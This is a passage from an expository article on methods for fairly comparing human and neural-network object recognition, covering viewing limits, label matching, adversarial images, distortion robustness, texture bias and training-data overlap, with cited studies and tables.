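| Accuracy (%) | People, brief view | Network | People, unlimited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy images | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Hard images | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Test with 90% easy images | 89.5 | 92.4 | 97.2 |
| Test with 50% easy images | 67.5 | 78.0 | 94.0 |

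The network is more accurate than people who see each image only briefly, but less accurate than people who can look for as long as they like. On the mostly easy test, both differences are under five points and might be mistaken for a tie. With more hard images, the network leads the first group by 10.5 points and trails the second by 16. Reporting accuracy separately for easy and hard images keeps the mix of images from affecting the comparison, as long as the people who rate the difficulty aren't the ones whose scores are compared with the network's.

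Testers can also limit the number of eye movements instead of the viewing time. *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) tracked people's eyes while they viewed 277 scenes, and removed each scene after two or four eye movements. The viewers then described what they had seen. In a separate experiment, people looked freely and pressed a key once they understood the scene. Limiting eye movements suits complicated scenes, in which people have to look at several places to understand what is happening.

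### What the eye and the screen leave out

A network receives every pixel equally sharply. People see fine detail and full colour only in roughly the central two degrees of their vision, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. In Funke's laboratory, where a chin rest kept people 60 centimetres from the screen, a drawing 256 pixels wide covered about six degrees. During a 100-millisecond display, most of the drawing therefore fell outside the sharpest part of their vision. A short display limits what people can see as well as how long they can think about it. Online studies add uncertainty because researchers don't control the distance or brightness of participants' screens.

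Some details of an image never reach the viewer's eye. An ordinary screen shows 256 levels of brightness for each colour, so rounding can erase a change much smaller than one level. A network that reads the original numbers can still respond to that change. This matters for adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Researchers have taken people's failure to notice such changes as a sign that humans and machines process information very differently. Firestone replies that if the screen doesn't show a change, or the change is too fine for the eye, people's failure to notice it is not evidence of how their brains process images.

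Elsayed and colleagues (2018) placed a model of the human retina in front of several networks, so that the networks received pictures with roughly the losses that an eye would cause. They then searched for changes to the pictures that still fooled the networks, for example by making them call a cat a dog. The altered cat had features that looked doglike to people, and people who saw it briefly tended to call it a dog. Nobody had trained the networks to imitate human answers, so at least part of the apparent difference between people and networks had come from the eye.

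The simulated retina may not fully explain the effect, because the changes also had to fool several networks at once. Firestone mentions similar results without a simulated retina. In one of them, a model turtle that many networks misclassified as a jigsaw puzzle had a visibly puzzle-like pattern on its shell. Changes that fool many different systems may have to resemble the wrong object. The people in the experiment also saw the pictures only briefly, and someone with time to look might well recognise the cat.

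Giving networks eye-like limits has had mixed success in reducing other failures. Firestone cites studies in which networks with a sharp centre and blurred surroundings, or with a first stage modelled on the brain's, coped better with distorted pictures. Srivastava and colleagues tested a network that combined a sharp view of the centre with a coarse view of the whole picture. Small changes to the crop disrupted its recognition less often than an ordinary network's, but still far more often than people's. A tester can check how much the eye's limits explain in a particular case by running the same network with and without a simulated retina, keeping the training the same. Both sets of answers can then be compared with those of people who saw the picture briefly and people who had unlimited time.

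## Matching the question and the possible answers

A person and a network can be shown the same picture under well-matched conditions and still be given different questions. Someone shown a beagle can say "dog", but a network trained on ImageNet has no such label, so it has to name a breed and can get it wrong.

Psychologists call "dog" an entry-level category, meaning the one people most naturally use to name a thing. "Animal" is broader and "German shepherd" is narrower. To compare people with networks, a tester has to get answers from both at the same level, which can be done in more than one way.

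### From 1,000 labels to 16

In their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues gave people 16 entry-level categories to click on and pooled the networks' labels into the same 16. They started from the 91 everyday categories of COCO, another image collection. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to find the ImageNet labels that belonged to each category, and kept 16 categories that were unambiguous and had enough pictures. According to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), a later study from the same group, these cover 227 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The group ignored the probabilities that the networks gave to the other 773. A network whose top label for a dog on a beach was "sandbar" was therefore not marked wrong for it, since participants could not choose "sandbar" either.

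The group has used three rules for the pooling. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), the single most probable label decided the category. In 2018 the team added up the shares of all the labels in a category, and by 2021 it was averaging them. The three rules can give three different answers for one picture, as in this invented case:

| Category | Number of labels | Highest single share | Sum of shares | Average share |
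|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.004 |
| Cat | 5 | **0.20** | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| Elephant | 2 | 0.08 | 0.14 | **0.070** |

The argument for averaging is that it corrects a bias from the training pictures. If a network has seen about equally many pictures for each label, it has seen fifty times as many dogs as elephants in this example, so it will favour dogs when a picture is unclear. That makes it more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate in an experiment where dogs and elephants appear equally often. Dividing each sum by the number of labels in its category removes the bias. *Partial success* calls this the optimal way to combine the shares when each of the 16 categories has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing.

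The argument assumes that the shares are accurate probabilities. Suppose a network gives the dog breeds 0.93 in total and the two elephants 0.02. The average share is 0.0093 for a dog breed and 0.01 for an elephant, so the answer is "elephant", which would be the right choice if the shares were accurate. But Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that with some distortions the networks became more certain again as the pictures got worse, which is a reason not to rely on such small numbers.

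Summing over labels has its own bias towards categories with many labels. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 tended to answer "dog" or "bird" for images scrambled by phase noise. The summing rule may have contributed to this, though it can hardly explain why the same network preferred "bottle" under another kind of noise. A cautious tester can score the networks by all three rules and report whether the conclusion changes.

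Another option is to retrain the last layer so that it has only 16 outputs. The group decided against this in 2021 because any training involves choices, such as which pictures to use, that could bias the result. In ShuffleNet, a small network, retraining the last layer would change more than half of all the weights.

### Finding the object and naming it

Kul and Wills (2026) retrained the networks' last layer in two of the three experiments in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*. Their pictures came from ObjectNet (Barbu et al., 2019), a collection of 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Paid online workers photographed everyday objects with a phone app, against many backgrounds and from many angles. ObjectNet's licence forbids fine-tuning networks on it. Networks that scored around 70% on ImageNet scored only around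 30% on ObjectNet.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argues that this drop in accuracy conflates two tasks, finding an object and naming it. ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet photographs tend to show several. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 photographs and gave six networks only the part inside the box. Their accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

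Cropping raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points over the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published. The gain over Borji's own runs on whole scenes was larger, because those runs had scored lower than theirs. Cropping means that a person has already found the object for the network, and it probably helps both by removing clutter and by making the object larger in the input. Borji (2020) estimated in *ObjectNet Dataset* that a gap of at least 15 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet would remain even under generous assumptions. The use of uncropped scenes therefore explains a large part of the networks' lower accuracy on ObjectNet, but not all of it.

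The human score from the original ObjectNet study also depends on what people were asked. People scored about 95% in a pilot study, but Borji points out that they had to mention the objects in the scene. Someone who lists a table, a cup and a banana gets credit for the banana without having to guess which one is the label, while a network scored on its first guess has to choose the right one.

### Ten options

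Kul and Wills tested three convolutional networks (VGG-19, InceptionV3 and ResNet-152), two vision transformers (ViT-B8 and ViT-L16) and CoCa, a model that learned from billions of pictures paired with text. CoCa classifies a picture by comparing it with a short written description of each category and choosing the closest match. A tester can therefore give it a new list of possible answers without changing its weights.

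In the first experiment, 25 people and the six models sorted 600 photographs into ten categories, such as mug, drill and plate. People saw each photograph once for 50 milliseconds and once for 200, each time followed by a mask, and had unlimited time to press a key. Kul and Wills gave every model except CoCa a new last layer for these categories and trained that layer on ImageNet photographs.

| Ten options | Accuracy |
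|---|---|
| People, 50 milliseconds | 86% |
| People, 200 milliseconds | 92% |
| CoCa | 92% |
| ViT-B8 | 90% |
| ViT-L16 | about 87% |

The convolutional networks did worse than people at both display times. To judge the other differences, Kul and Wills used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are if there is a real difference than if there is none. CoCa scored six points higher than people at 50 milliseconds, but the Bayes factor was 3, which is weak evidence of a real difference. At 200 milliseconds it was 0.20, which means the results were five times more probable if there was no difference between CoCa and people.

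People did far better than the convolutional networks on baskets, plates and vases, while every model did at least as well as people on drills, plungers and safety pins. The choice of categories produced much of this contrast. Kul and Wills ranked ObjectNet's categories by how well convolutional networks did on them and picked some from the top, middle and bottom, without considering what people find hard. If six of the categories had been hard for the convolutional networks instead of three, those networks would have looked much worse overall.

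### Free naming against 1,000 labels

For the second experiment, Kul and Wills had eight volunteers name ObjectNet photographs. They kept 270 photographs from nine categories, all of which the eight volunteers had named the same way. They cropped half of these to the object and left the other half as whole scenes. One group of 25 people saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, and another 25 looked for as long as they wanted. Everyone then typed one word for the object that stood out. The models couldn't name things freely, so each chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, without retraining.

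| Accuracy (%) | Cropped to the object | Whole scene |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 96 | 94 |
| People, 50 milliseconds | 83 | 71 |
| CoCa | 75 | 70 |

On the same whole scenes, CoCa scores within one point of people who had only a glimpse and 24 points below people who had time to look. CoCa's answers are the same in both comparisons. With 135 scenes, the standard error of its score is about 4 points, so chance could easily produce the one-point gap but can't plausibly explain the 24-point gap.

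The third experiment used the same 270 photographs, this time all as whole scenes, with nine answer options and a 50-millisecond display. CoCa scored 92% and people scored 86%. Across the experiments, which all used pictures from a single set, CoCa scored six points higher than people, tied with them, or scored 24 points lower.

CoCa's drop from 92% to 70% is the study's clearest measure of how much a short list of labels helps. Kul and Wills mostly attribute the models' poor results in the second experiment to the loss of fine-tuning. That may be right for the other five, whose last layer changed along with the list, but CoCa was not fine-tuned in any experiment. The main change for CoCa was that its list grew from nine labels to 1,000. Lucky guesses explain very little of the drop, since correcting for chance only lowers the 92% to 91%. The short list must have helped mostly by leaving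 out labels that CoCa would have confused with the right one.

People were also less accurate without a list of options, with accuracy at 50 milliseconds falling from 86% to 71%. When they could type anything, they often mistook helmets for balls, mugs, bowls or plates. The nine options didn't include "ball" or "bowl", but helmets were still the hardest category, at 74%.

Researchers also have to mark free answers, and how they do so affects the score. Kul and Wills corrected people's spelling, treated "television" as "TV", and accepted answers that contained the right word, such as "vase and flowers". These decisions are reasonable, but a model that chose one label from a list of 1,000 could not name both the vase and the flowers.

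Kul and Wills conclude that cluttered scenes hurt the models more than people. This doesn't hold for CoCa, which scored 5 points lower on whole scenes than on crops, while people with a 50-millisecond view scored 12 points lower. The crops and scenes were different photographs, so small differences between their scores are weak evidence about clutter. In 43.7% of the whole scenes, the object was also somewhere odd, such as a plate on a bed, which probably made those scenes harder for both people and models.

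### Differences between individuals

The third experiment tested 398 people online. Their average was the same 86% as in the first experiment, and CoCa again scored 92%, but the Bayes factor for CoCa's lead rose from 3 to more than 1,000. ViT-B8 also beat people convincingly. A model may therefore appear to "match" people only because too few participants were tested to detect a gap.

Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, more than twice CoCa's lead over the average. Everyone took the test twice, with a five-minute break to solve anagrams, so that Kul and Wills could measure each person's consistency. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.85, but the highest value was almost ten times the lowest. People near the bottom gave largely unrelated answers to the same pictures in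 the two sessions, so they were probably guessing in at least one of them.

Kul and Wills then looked at whether people did better on some categories than others. For each person, they took every pair of the nine categories and recorded whether the person did better on one or about equally well on both. This gave 103 different patterns in the first session. In the most common pattern, shown by 65% of people, performance was about equal on all nine categories. Most departures from this pattern involved helmets. CoCa was the only model that matched it, and Kul and Wills take this as a sign that models trained on both pictures and language come closer to human recognition.

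The evidence for that is fairly weak. CoCa had the highest score, and an observer who gets nearly everything right has little room for weak categories. The convolutional networks were almost bound to show an uneven pattern, because Kul and Wills had picked these categories for being easy or hard for such networks. ViT-B8 is a better comparison because it scored only two points below CoCa, and it still had strengths and weaknesses that no person showed. But this compares only two models, and they differed in their training data and design as well as in their use of language. People's patterns also weren't very stable, as 40% of participants had a different one in the second session.

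The answer format also affects how similar the errors of people and models appear. With ten options, each picture has only nine wrong answers, so two observers who are both wrong will sometimes choose the same answer by chance. This happens much less often when one of them types freely and the other has 1,000 labels. Kul and Wills found that people and models often gave different wrong answers, most often for the whole scenes in the naming experiment, and they accept that the format explains part of this.

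### How far the 24 points can be trusted

The naming experiment kept only pictures that all eight volunteers gave the same name. Borji found that some ObjectNet pictures are extremely hard for people, and this rule removes most of them. The human scores are therefore probably higher than they would be on a random sample of ObjectNet. The models' scores may be higher too, if the same pictures are hard for them, so it isn't certain how much the filter added to the gap between humans and models.

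There is also no neutral way to match free naming with a choice of 1,000 labels. People could use any word they knew but had to come up with it themselves, while the models chose from a fixed list that always included the right answer. Kul and Wills suggest testing people on all 1,000 labels in future, but Russakovsky and colleagues found this extremely hard for untrained people. It would be easier to change the models' task, since current vision-language models can name the most prominent object in a single word, as the participants did.

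Such a test would be worth running because the models in this study are old. CoCa dates from 2022, and Kul and Wills used a public version of it because its developers hadn't released the strongest one. The 24-point gap was measured on that version and may not hold for GPT-6-Astra or other recent models. The effect of the answer list is more likely to carry over, since any model that confuses similar things will do better when the list leaves out the similar options.

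### Choosing the wrong options

Which answers are offered matters more than how many there are. Deciding whether a picture shows a violin or a teapot is easier than deciding whether it shows a violin or a viola, even though chance level is 50% in both cases.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) traces conflicting findings about vision-language models to problems of this kind. In multiple-choice tests, wrong options that were too easy to rule out inflated the models' scores. When the models were given the full list of categories, testers discarded answers that weren't on it. When the models could answer freely, they appeared to do worse only because testers matched their answers poorly to the official labels.

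The rule for scoring answers that aren't on the list can change the result of a comparison. Suppose a model gives 80 correct answers, 10 wrong ones, and 10 that aren't on the list, such as "puppy" where the list has "dog". If the tester leaves out the last ten, the model scores 80 out of 90, or 89%. If the tester counts them as errors, it scores 80%. If someone reads them and finds that eight mean the right thing, it scores 88%. With a human baseline of 85%, the model would score above humans under the first and third rules and below them under the second. Many reports don't describe the rule they used.

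### Labels for pictures that look like noise

The choice of wrong options is also central to a dispute over whether people and networks see anything in common in certain generated images. Researchers can generate patterns that a network labels with near certainty but that look to people like abstract shapes or television static. The researchers who made one well-known set called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but had not tested this on people.

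Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 adversarial patterns and asked which label a machine had given to each. When choosing between the network's label and a random one from the set, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. They still favoured it, though less strongly, when the alternative was the network's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance. The results were similar when people were simply asked "What is this?", so they didn't depend on asking people to think like a machine.

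Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found much weaker agreement than the 88% suggests. That figure is the percentage of participants counted as agreeing with the network. Chance predicts one match in 48, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing, as did half of those with exactly one. People guessing at random would score about 45% on this measure. The average participant matched the network on 10% of the patterns, or about five of the 48. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched it on as many as half.

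Dujmović and colleagues then asked people to choose among four labels for each of ten of the patterns. One of the four was always the network's label. The other three were random for one group, while for the second group they named objects that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, the network called one pattern with a bright orange curve a volcano, and the second group had to choose among a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The last column of the table shows agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is guessing and 1 is complete agreement.

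| Options besides the network's label | Agreement | Chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random label | 74.2% | 50% | 0.48 |
| The network's second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 0.23 |
| The 47 other labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 0.08 |
| Three random labels (ten patterns) | 49.8% | 25% | 0.33 |
| Three look-alike labels (same ten patterns) | 28.5% | 25% | 0.05 |

The last two rows use the same patterns and the same network labels, but replacing random alternatives with similar-looking ones removed most of the agreement between people and the network. The network had been more than 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people use a rough feature, such as a colour or a curve, to rule out options that obviously don't fit, and then guess among the rest.

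The choice of pattern also mattered. For the same ten categories, agreement was well above chance when people saw the pattern that others had judged most like the category, and below chance when they saw the one judged least like it. Agreement was at chance for new static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues generated. Zhou and Firestone had found 29% agreement for eight older images of that kind, where chance was 12.5%.

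The look-alike test also has a weakness, because the researchers picked the similar labels by eye to find alternatives that people would plausibly choose. Options picked to compete with the network's label make agreement harder, whereas random options make it easier. In a later experiment with patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks, agreement with similar-looking options fell below chance, which means that people preferred the alternatives. Neither 28.5% nor 74% is therefore the true level of agreement.

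Firestone, who reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' article for the journal, replied in comments published with it that he and Zhou had only set out to refute the claim that the patterns were totally unrecognisable. He compared this to testing a claim that a diet is totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, however little each of them loses. He also reported that Nguyen, one of the patterns' makers, now agreed that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement. Firestone is right on this narrow point, because the reanalysis showed above-chance average agreement in all of the original experiments. But agreement on five patterns out of 48 is still poor evidence that people and networks recognise objects in the same way.

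The network's confidence is harder to interpret. Zhou and Firestone point out that softmax can turn a modest preference into a share close to 1, and that a group of people's votes, put through a similar formula, might look just as confident. This argument could work for their eight static-like images, since people's most common choice matched the network's label for six of them, but it can't work for most of the 48 patterns. When people chose among all 48 labels, their most common choice differed from the network's for at least three-quarters of the patterns, so the formula would have made the group look confident in a different answer.

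Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle changes made to ordinary photographs to fool networks can also sway people. The effects may be small, however. Dujmović and colleagues note that in the earlier experiment with cats altered to resemble dogs, the changes lowered people's accuracy by less than 10%, while networks got the altered pictures wrong with high confidence.

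Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily identify the patterns without seeing the possible labels. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one. A network with a fixed list of labels can't make this distinction, and neither could the people in these experiments, because they had to pick a label every time. A tester could add "none of these" to people's options, or let them type what they see before any labels appear. The network would need a similar option, such as having the tester record no answer when its score falls below a threshold set beforehand on other images.

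## Accounting for what each side has learned

A human and a network can be given the same pictures, viewing time and list of answers, yet differ in how much experience they have with such pictures. A network trained only on clean photographs has no experience with noisy ones, while most adults have looked through snow, dusk and dirty windows. If the network performs worse on noisy photographs, the tester has to determine whether it lacks an ability or only practice.

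### Twelve distortions

Geirhos and colleagues ran the classic experiment on this question in 2018. They first compared people with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using images distorted in twelve ways. People gave 82,880 answers in total. Five or six people were tested on each distortion except greyscale, which had three.

| Result | Distortions |
|---|---|
| People and networks about equal | Greyscale, false colours |
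| People slightly better | Low contrast, scrambled phase, equalised mix of coarse and fine detail |
| People much better | Uniform noise, blur, removal of all but the fine detail, rotation, three kinds of computer-generated warping |

To find out whether training on distorted images would close the gap, the team trained new networks from random weights. Each was a ResNet-50 with 16 outputs, trained on the images in the 16 categories, which make up about a fifth of ImageNet. The team trained one network on clean colour pictures and each of the others on a single distortion. They left out the warped pictures, which took too long to generate in such numbers, and added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

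Wherever human scores were available, each specialised network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. The ResNet-50 design and the usual training methods are therefore good enough to handle heavy noise. But training on one distortion helped only a little with a few others and made the network worse at some. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and the reverse was also true.

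The team then tried training two networks on a wider variety of images, covering every distortion in the set but one. Both did well on the distortions they had trained on, but they scored 11 to 14% on the noise left out, where guessing gives 6.25%. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%. Corrected for chance, the two networks scored 0.05 to 0.08 on the noise, compared with at least 0.68 for the network trained on it.

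This is strong evidence that the networks hadn't learned a general way of ignoring noise. The comparison with people is less complete, because the study didn't test people on salt-and-pepper noise, and the claim that they would find it about as easy as uniform noise rests on informal comparison. The study did measure how well people handle uniform noise, so the contrast between them and the network that never trained on uniform noise is safer to cite.

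The specialised networks' win over people also needs qualifying, because the networks had far more training. Each network went through roughly 250,000 pictures 100 times and was given the correct answer every time. People had about ten minutes of practice, and in the group's later studies, which followed the same procedure, all of that practice was on undistorted pictures. The result therefore doesn't show how well people would do after weeks of naming noisy pictures with feedback.

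### Texture, shape and a change of diet

Practice with noise may transfer so badly partly because networks rely on fine surface detail, which each kind of noise disturbs differently. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured this reliance with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They told human participants that there was no right or wrong answer. To keep recognition failures out of the result, they built the pictures only from objects and textures that all four tested networks had recognised. Of the answers that named either the shape or the texture, they counted how many named the shape.

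| Observer | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

A network can classify many ImageNet photographs correctly without learning shape. One that could use only patches nine pixels square, far too small to contain an outline, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy. Researchers therefore made a training set in which texture was useless by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which roughly kept the shapes but replaced the surfaces. On the repainted pictures, the patch-based network's accuracy was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them followed shape in 81% of its answers.

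| Top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50 | Tested on photographs | Tested on repainted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Trained on repainted pictures | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The network did fairly well on photographs after training on paintings, but was nearly useless on paintings after training on photographs. The network trained on repainted pictures also beat the ordinary one on every distortion in the 2018 set except blur, and came close to people, without having trained on any of those distortions. Training on noise had produced the opposite result, so the kind of variety in the training set seems to matter more than the amount. Training on repainted pictures alone lowered top-1 accuracy on clean photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on photographs and repainted pictures together brought it back to 74.6%.

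In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) got networks to give more answers based on shape without retraining them, by blurring the test pictures. With blurring, a standard ResNet-101 followed shape in 80% of its answers, about as often as the ResNet-50 that had trained on repainted pictures. OpenCLIP, a much larger network that learned from about two billion pictures and captions, went from 60% to 96%, the same as people. The best amount of blur removed close to the same detail that the human eye and early visual system lose when a picture appears for 200 milliseconds.

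These networks must already have been able to use shape, or blurring could not have revealed it. That supports Firestone's advice to give machines human-like limits before concluding that they lack an ability. But blurring removes the texture a network would have used without changing the network's preference. The measure also ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, so a network can score highly while recognising few of the pictures. In this case the loss of accuracy was modest, with OpenCLIP falling from 78% to 72% across a wider set of distorted pictures.

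### A thousand times more pictures

That wider set of 17 tests comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, the group's 2021 study. Twelve repeat the earlier distortions, and the other five use sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, repainted pictures and the conflicts between shape and texture. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers, and the team ran 52 networks. The table shows some of their average scores, with the human average as Wolff and colleagues report it.

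| Observer | Training pictures | Accuracy on the 17 tests |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-M version) | 14 million | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL version) | 940 million | 67.7% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| People | | 72% |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |

Training set size affected accuracy more than anything else the team examined. The three ResNet-50 rows suggest that the gain shrinks as the set grows. Going from about one million pictures to 14 million added 9.5 points, while going from 14 million to 940 million added only 2.3. The networks also differed in their labels and training methods, so these gains can't be attributed to size alone.

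The team tested whether CLIP, which learned by matching web pictures with their captions, copes well with distortions because captions are better labels than ImageNet's. They had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. The new labels didn't help it cope with distortions, which ruled out that explanation. Training networks on pictures altered to fool them is another common remedy, but the more of this training networks had, the worse they did on ordinary distortions. Just rotating the picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

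Newer networks still outscore people on these tests. Wolff and colleagues report 78% for OpenCLIP and 80% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. Neither beats Noisy Student's score from 2021. The scoring method probably doesn't explain the networks' lead. If anything, it helps people, because the averages leave out any level of distortion at which people got less than 20% right. However, the 200-millisecond display may lower people's scores.

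An average also hides where each side is strong. In 2021 the best networks did better than people on twelve of the tests, but people did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and images whose shape and texture conflict. In nearly all of these, fine texture is missing or misleading.

### Unfamiliar to whom?

All 17 tests were meant to be unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet, but a network trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures may have been trained on many of the same distortions. *Partial success* notes in a footnote that CLIP had probably never been trained on the warped pictures or the cats with elephant skin, but probably had been trained on plenty of greyscale and low-contrast pictures. If so, its scores on the greyscale and low-contrast tests measure performance on familiar data.

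The simplest form of the problem is training data that contains exact copies of test pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for near-duplicates of test pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures and captions. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training pictures. A CLIP network trained on LAION recognised 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate.

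That pattern alone doesn't prove that the duplicates raised CLIP's scores, since common objects are both easier to recognise and more likely to have a match. So the team retrained CLIP after removing every training picture that resembled a test picture more closely than any ImageNet picture did. The remaining training pictures were no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's are, and CLIP's scores fell only slightly.

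*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that it was premature to conclude from the earlier study that CLIP copes with unfamiliar pictures. That study had removed training pictures that looked like particular test sketches, but had kept sketches of other things. To count them, the team labelled thousands of pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or unclear, and trained a program to sort the rest.

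| Training set | Renditions, at least |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.4%, about 5,000 pictures |
| LAION without duplicates | 7.9%, about 16 million |
| The set cleaned in 2023 | 6.4%, about 12 million |

The team then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that the program had classified as photographs with high confidence. This network did clearly worse on sketches, paintings and other renditions than CLIP normally does. The two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognize a sketch of a violin without having seen that particular sketch, but much of its success with sketches depends on having seen other sketches in training.

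The 2024 result should worry an engineer who wants to know how a network will handle a kind of picture that nobody anticipated. As a test of relative ability, though, it is uneven, because it compares a network that has seen only photographs with an adult who grew up with picture books. Removing drawings from the network's training data makes the test unfamiliar only to the network.

### Distortions that nobody has met

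The comparison is better matched when the distortion is new to both sides. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that they thought were too strange to be common even on the web. These include mosaics built from small unrelated pictures, stickers pasted all over the object, and pictures broken up into bent vertical lines. Nineteen students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories, with a bonus for good scores. The team compared the students with 58 networks, and also tested the vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of the set.

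The best networks matched the best people on mosaics, vertical lines and "glitched" pictures, although people beat every network on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The best network did far better than the best person on stickers, overlaid geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

Several choices in the design favoured people, which makes the networks' win more convincing. Li and colleagues picked the distortions after simpler ones proved too easy for networks in early tests. They also used the best person's score at each level of distortion, although each of the 19 people gave only 600 answers in total. If those answers were spread evenly over six distortions and five strengths, each person's score at one level would be based on 20 pictures, and luck could lift the best of 19 people from a true 60% to about 80%. The best network was also selected, from 58,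 but each network was tested on thousands of pictures per level, so luck adds little to its score.

It is harder to establish whether the distortions were new to the networks. Li and colleagues point out that LAION-C is harder for networks than older tests, but a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. They also found that, on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while an older test is about 40 from it. LAION-C is therefore more unusual, but the training data may still have included similar pictures, since the web contains collages and stickers.

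They also trained one large network on 336,000 pictures with these same distortions, to check that enough of each object remained to be recognised.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Undistorted pictures | 99.8 | 99.2 |

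The second column shows that the information was there. Li and colleagues warn against concluding more from it, because the trained network probably used clues that people don't use. Only the first column is a fair comparison for students who had no such training.

### A lifetime of looking

People bring their own visual experience to the test, and experimenters can't remove it. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this experience can't fully explain how well people recognise distorted images. Someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade, and nobody grows up seeing computer-generated warps. A critic can answer that confetti looks a lot like snow or falling leaves. Both may be right, because there is no agreed measure of how unfamiliar an image is to a person or a network.

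The amount of human experience is just as hard to pin down. A rough count treats each resting place of the eyes as one picture. People move their eyes about three times a second, so someone awake for 12 hours a day takes in about 130,000 such pictures a day and 47 million a year. At that rate:

| Training set | Time a person needs to take in as many pictures |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 10 days |
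| CLIP, 400 million | 8½ years |
| SWSL, 940 million | 20 years |

By this count, a five-year-old has seen well over 200 million pictures, which seems to contradict the old complaint that networks need far more data than children, but the answer depends on what is counted. Networks go through their pictures many times. The CLIP networks of 2023 went through about 200 million pictures 32 times, which would take a person 135 years. A child's pictures mostly show the same few rooms and faces, and hardly any are labelled. A tester who says that one side learned from less should state whether "less" refers to separate scenes, glances, or labelled examples.

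Studies that directly compare people and networks have mostly found that people need less visual experience. *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics* (Huber, Mast and Wichmann, 2024) cites two of them. Orhan (2021) estimated that networks learning without labels would need orders of magnitude more visual experience than people to recognise objects as well in realistic scenes. Huber and two colleagues reported in 2023 that children cope with distorted pictures after much less exposure than networks need. Children are especially useful for this comparison because they have had less time to see unusual pictures. If they cope nearly as well as adults, long experience is a poor explanation of the adults' success, though a few years of experience may be enough.

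### Learning the same new objects

Huber and colleagues took a different route and gave both sides something new to learn. They used a program that imitates growth and evolution to make three families of lumpy three-dimensional objects, which they named Lauz, Puns and Eulf. Twelve people and six networks learned to tell the families apart from the same 36 pictures. The experiment had six rounds:

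1. The learner classified each of the 36 training pictures and found out the correct answer. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask.
2. The learner classified 51 new pictures without feedback. These showed either a training object from a new angle or an object that had not appeared before.

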